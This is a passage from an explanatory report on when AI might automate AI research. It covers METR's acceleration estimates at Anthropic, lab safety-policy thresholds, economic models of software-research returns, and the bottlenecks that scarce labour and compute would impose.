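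Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports or reluctant volunteers by comparing what people and AI agents spend to make the same progress. METR has studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Past human entries give a cost curve to compare with the agents' spending. But as 4o4-ai points out, the record of entries leaves out ideas that failed, and what works for a model with 124 million parameters may not work for one a thousand times larger. The contest also covers only pretraining.

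### Which thresholds AI has reached

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster progress driven by AI. According to Cotra, a lab crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed this threshold by early November. METR's central estimate supports her only if March 2024 to October 2025 is a fair measure of the fastest earlier rate, and METR warns that progress in that period may have been unusually slow.

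In April, Anthropic described the acceleration due to AI as well short of a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

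On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that Anthropic had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based the statement to investors on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

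Meeting this threshold doesn't mean that AI has automated research. A lab could double its pace without replacing a single researcher.

| Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's doubling of progress due to AI | Declared met, based partly on expected models | METR estimates about 2 times, with roughly 80% of the increase due to AI |
| OpenAI's research intern | Declared reached | Agents complete about a third of day-long tasks unaided |
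| Automated Coder | Not demonstrated | AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Not reached | OpenAI reports strong progress towards its 2028 goal |
| Aschenbrenner's full replacement | Not reached | AI cannot yet make the most important training contributions alone |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Not reached | The same limit applies |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not reached | It requires expert ability far beyond AI research |

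The Automated Coder may be the closest of the unmet thresholds, but its projected date depends almost entirely on which speed-up measurement is used. If the 12-fold figure from October were accurate, Kokotajlo's uplift formula, with his other median estimates unchanged, would put the Automated Coder four months away, in February 2027. With Kwa's 2.5-fold estimate for the spring, the formula would put it about 18 months away, in late 2027. A high speed-up is also only indirect evidence for the milestone, which depends on whether a lab would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

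Tests of whether AI can do a researcher's job show less progress than the speed-up figures do. Anthropic tests how well its models could substitute for its own researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%. In November, Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and none met the standard it had set for an employee.

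Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. These delays will make METR's measurement harder to repeat, because Anthropic's progress could slow in 2027 even if AI becomes more useful to its researchers.

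## How feedback and scarce experiment compute affect the date

A straight-line extrapolation of past growth in effective compute omits two effects that move the projected date in opposite directions. AI that does part of the research can speed up progress long before it does all of it, which could make the date earlier. But both human and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips could make the date later.

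Faster progress changes a distant date much more than a near one. On a middle estimate, the largest models of December 2026 have 3.8 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one OOM a year, the total reaches his 5 OOMs in February 2028. At twice that pace, roughly the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, it reaches them in July 2027, seven months earlier. If automated research needs 10 OOMs instead, doubling the pace moves the date from early 2033 to early 2030. These dates assume the faster pace stays constant, but it could rise as AI improves, or fall as researchers run out of easy ideas.

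### Returns to software research

Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can then look for further improvements. Those improvements also get harder to find. Economists compare the two effects using the returns to software research, which are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With returns of r,

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

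Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If returns are 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so the time stays the same. If returns are 2, the work grows only 1.41 times while the number of researchers still doubles, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If returns are 0.5, the work quadruples and each doubling takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

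2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Returns above 1 therefore produce progress that keeps accelerating without any more chips or people, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. With returns below 1, AI still makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but progress slows down over time.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 OOMs after full automation before it reaches effective limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of effective compute growth.

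### What the published estimates say

Researchers estimate returns by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, returns are log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found central estimates above 1, but warned that the data and the models behind them were poor. Erdil and colleagues got a lower figure from the history of chess programs. Tadepalli compares these estimates with his own:

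| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

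The highest central value is less certain than its range suggests. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the shortcut between layers that transformers took largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort from OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while efficiency grew threefold. With compute as two-thirds of research spending, those figures give returns of about 0.96, which is half the estimate based on papers and below the threshold.

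Applying the theory to automated AI research is also a stretch. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply that number by thousands. Taken literally, the formula implies that enough AI researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. But real experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

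### More AI labour or more kinds of work

Most of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and whom no number of first-year computer science students could replace. His October 2026 model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

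- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the lab gets more and more AI labour for some tasks, but people become the bottleneck on the others. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

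A formula shows how tight the human bottleneck is. Let L be the research capacity of the human staff alone, α the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The most research the lab can do, even with unlimited AI labour, is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation. With half of all tasks automated, the limit is

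L × 0.5^(−1/0.39) ≈ 5.9 × L

So research capacity can rise at most about sixfold. In his model, capacity doubles when a lab's AI labour equals its human labour, rises 4.3-fold when AI labour is ten times human labour, and rises 5.5-fold when it is a hundred times human labour.

Automating more tasks raises the limit, to 62-fold at 80% of tasks and 366-fold at 90%. But nobody has measured σ for AI research. With half of tasks automated, the limit rises from 2-fold to 59-fold as σ goes from 0 to 0.83, the range he considers. The sixfold limit therefore illustrates the bottleneck but is a poor basis for a forecast.

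### Returns of 1.07 and 3.45

Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by the growth rate of lab staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. Both rates are in natural logarithms and correspond to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. By this estimate, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that an explosion requires.

Capability returns measure how many times the human-bottleneck limit doubles when research effort doubles. Nobody has a complete list of which research tasks are automated, so he uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. He combines this with a horizon doubling time of 131 days and counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth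 that he attributes to software, because an explosion has to happen without more training compute. He gets capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the limit about 11-fold.

That looks comfortably above 1, but the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours (18.5 at most). If he includes every task longer than an hour, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. The gap between METR's tests and real work matters less here, since the formula uses only the growth of the horizon. OpenAI's data on real tasks imply a doubling time of about 150 days, which would lower the result only to 3.

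Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the simulations, and capability returns exceeded 1 in 85%. The 49% in which both exceeded 1 are the simulations with an explosion.

The 49% is the share of simulations that pass the test when the inputs come from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. He thinks noisy data from past AI development couldn't support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right. The result also depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

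The model doesn't give a date for automated research either. It tests whether progress would keep accelerating in the long run, and it assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so research never becomes fully automated. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges is a critical omission.

### How strong the feedback is now

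*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the ECI to estimate how strong the feedback is now. Acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. With the ECI rising 14 points a year, productivity would grow 3.3-fold a year at 9% per point and 7-fold at 15%. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong, and the effect seems to be getting stronger. But it suggests that AI can speed up research considerably, as METR found, while the feedback is still too weak to sustain the acceleration.

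Progress could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles. The gains from tuning software for particular chips are also limited, and AI may be especially good at this work because the results are easy to check.

### Why experiments could hold research back

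Finding a better training method takes ideas and experiments to test them. If automation supplies a million researchers but no extra chips for their experiments, most of them may have to wait. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is.

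Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all, and looked at how the labs' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They got two opposite answers:

- Measured in total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.
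- Measured in experiments close to the size of the best models, it is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour then can't replace experiments at all.

The answers differ because frontier models kept growing. Each operation became much cheaper, and labs responded by using far more compute per person, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But a near-frontier experiment needed more operations every year, and its price rose faster than wages.

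Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-size experiments a lab can run stays constant, so the second estimate depends on changes in headcount. They warn that this could make it badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they price compute differently.

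Ho and Whitfill work through the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1. If compute is two-thirds of research spending, then

research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

With fixed experiment compute, ten times the labour gives 2.2 times the research effort. The returns to software research also fall by two-thirds, so even the highest central estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63. On these assumptions, an explosion would require returns above 3 before this reduction.

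If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, there is a hard limit on how much AI labour can speed up software progress. Tom Davidson illustrates this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an elasticity of 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent AI could speed up progress only about 30-fold. That figure matches a formula that gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the limit is less than eightfold.

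Training runs may also be a bottleneck. Some of the most important past improvements saved much more compute in large models than in small ones. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that existing models of the feedback don't count larger training runs as a source of software progress, so they give researchers too much of the credit. Researchers also can't always recognise a good idea in a small test. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work at small scale and fail at large scale. Small tests can also hide an idea's value. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was hardly a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

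### How labs might get around the bottleneck

Researchers could learn more from smaller experiments. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, a lab can run a thousand small trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. Whitfill and Wu's conclusions still hold if the ability to extrapolate stays fixed, because the number of trials still can't grow without more compute. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, scarce compute would limit progress less.

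Davidson thinks extrapolation from small experiments already works well, since algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can afford. Past progress may therefore have depended on growing experiment compute.

More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A lab that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability can run twice as many trials at that level on the same chips. But if the trials have to match the best model's ability, and the lab uses its new efficiency to make that model better, the number of useful trials doesn't rise.

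The hard limits are uncertain because they depend on where the calculation starts. For a lab with all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula would give a maximum speed-up of 30-fold, yet today's labs surely progress more than 30 times as fast as that lab would. Nobody has correctly measured how scarce compute already is, so a limit calculated from the present is unreliable too.

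Better data might need less compute to test than new model designs do. Epoch AI's Ho suggests that AI could perhaps make rapid progress just by building better practice problems for reinforcement learning. He also thinks efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the estimated returns. He still leans against an explosion because he expects strong compute bottlenecks, and he puts the chance of 5 OOMs of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

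Compute will still be growing in 2027. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and OpenAI's computing power recently grew about fourfold a year. Aschenbrenner's date therefore doesn't require a software intelligence explosion. But if the largest training runs also grow about fourfold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run stays about the same, and running automated researchers also uses some of the chips. This is a reason to expect research to speed up by much less than the supply of AI labour grows, but not a reason to expect no speed-up.

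### The data that would settle it

Labs already have much of the missing information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There is no public figure for how much compute goes to AI labour or how fast that amount is growing.

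Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. Some of them track safety and human oversight, while these five bear most directly on the date:

| Metric | What it could show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Whether efficiency is growing faster | Larger training runs can raise efficiency without new ideas |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | A change in company priorities looks similar |
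| Number of researchers | Whether a lab needs fewer people | People can become more valuable just before full automation |
| Compute by type of use | How much goes to experiments and how much to AI researchers | Labs may classify their work differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and bigger training runs also change it |

The accounting data should be fairly easy to collect, but competitors could learn a lot from a breakdown of compute. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry-wide totals. They also warn that the metrics could barely change at the most important moment. AI might do almost everything while one human task, such as setting the direction of research, holds back the rest. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically.

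A list of tasks would make such a bottleneck easier to see. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, including monitoring training runs and keeping large clusters working. (O\*NET is a database of American occupations that economists use to study automation.) Each task is scored from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Repeating the scoring over time would track what Aschenbrenner had to guess when he extended effective compute to the level of an AI researcher. However, the scores are subjective, and future AI may not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues. Anthropic has made a longer list for its own work, with 378 categories weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli couldn't use it because the company published only the totals.

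Even complete records would not settle how well researchers can substitute for compute, because labs choose their staff and compute together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. If researchers with a tenth of the compute find nearly as many improvements, experiment compute is a weak bottleneck. The improvements would also have to work in a full-size training run, and very few organisations can afford to check that.
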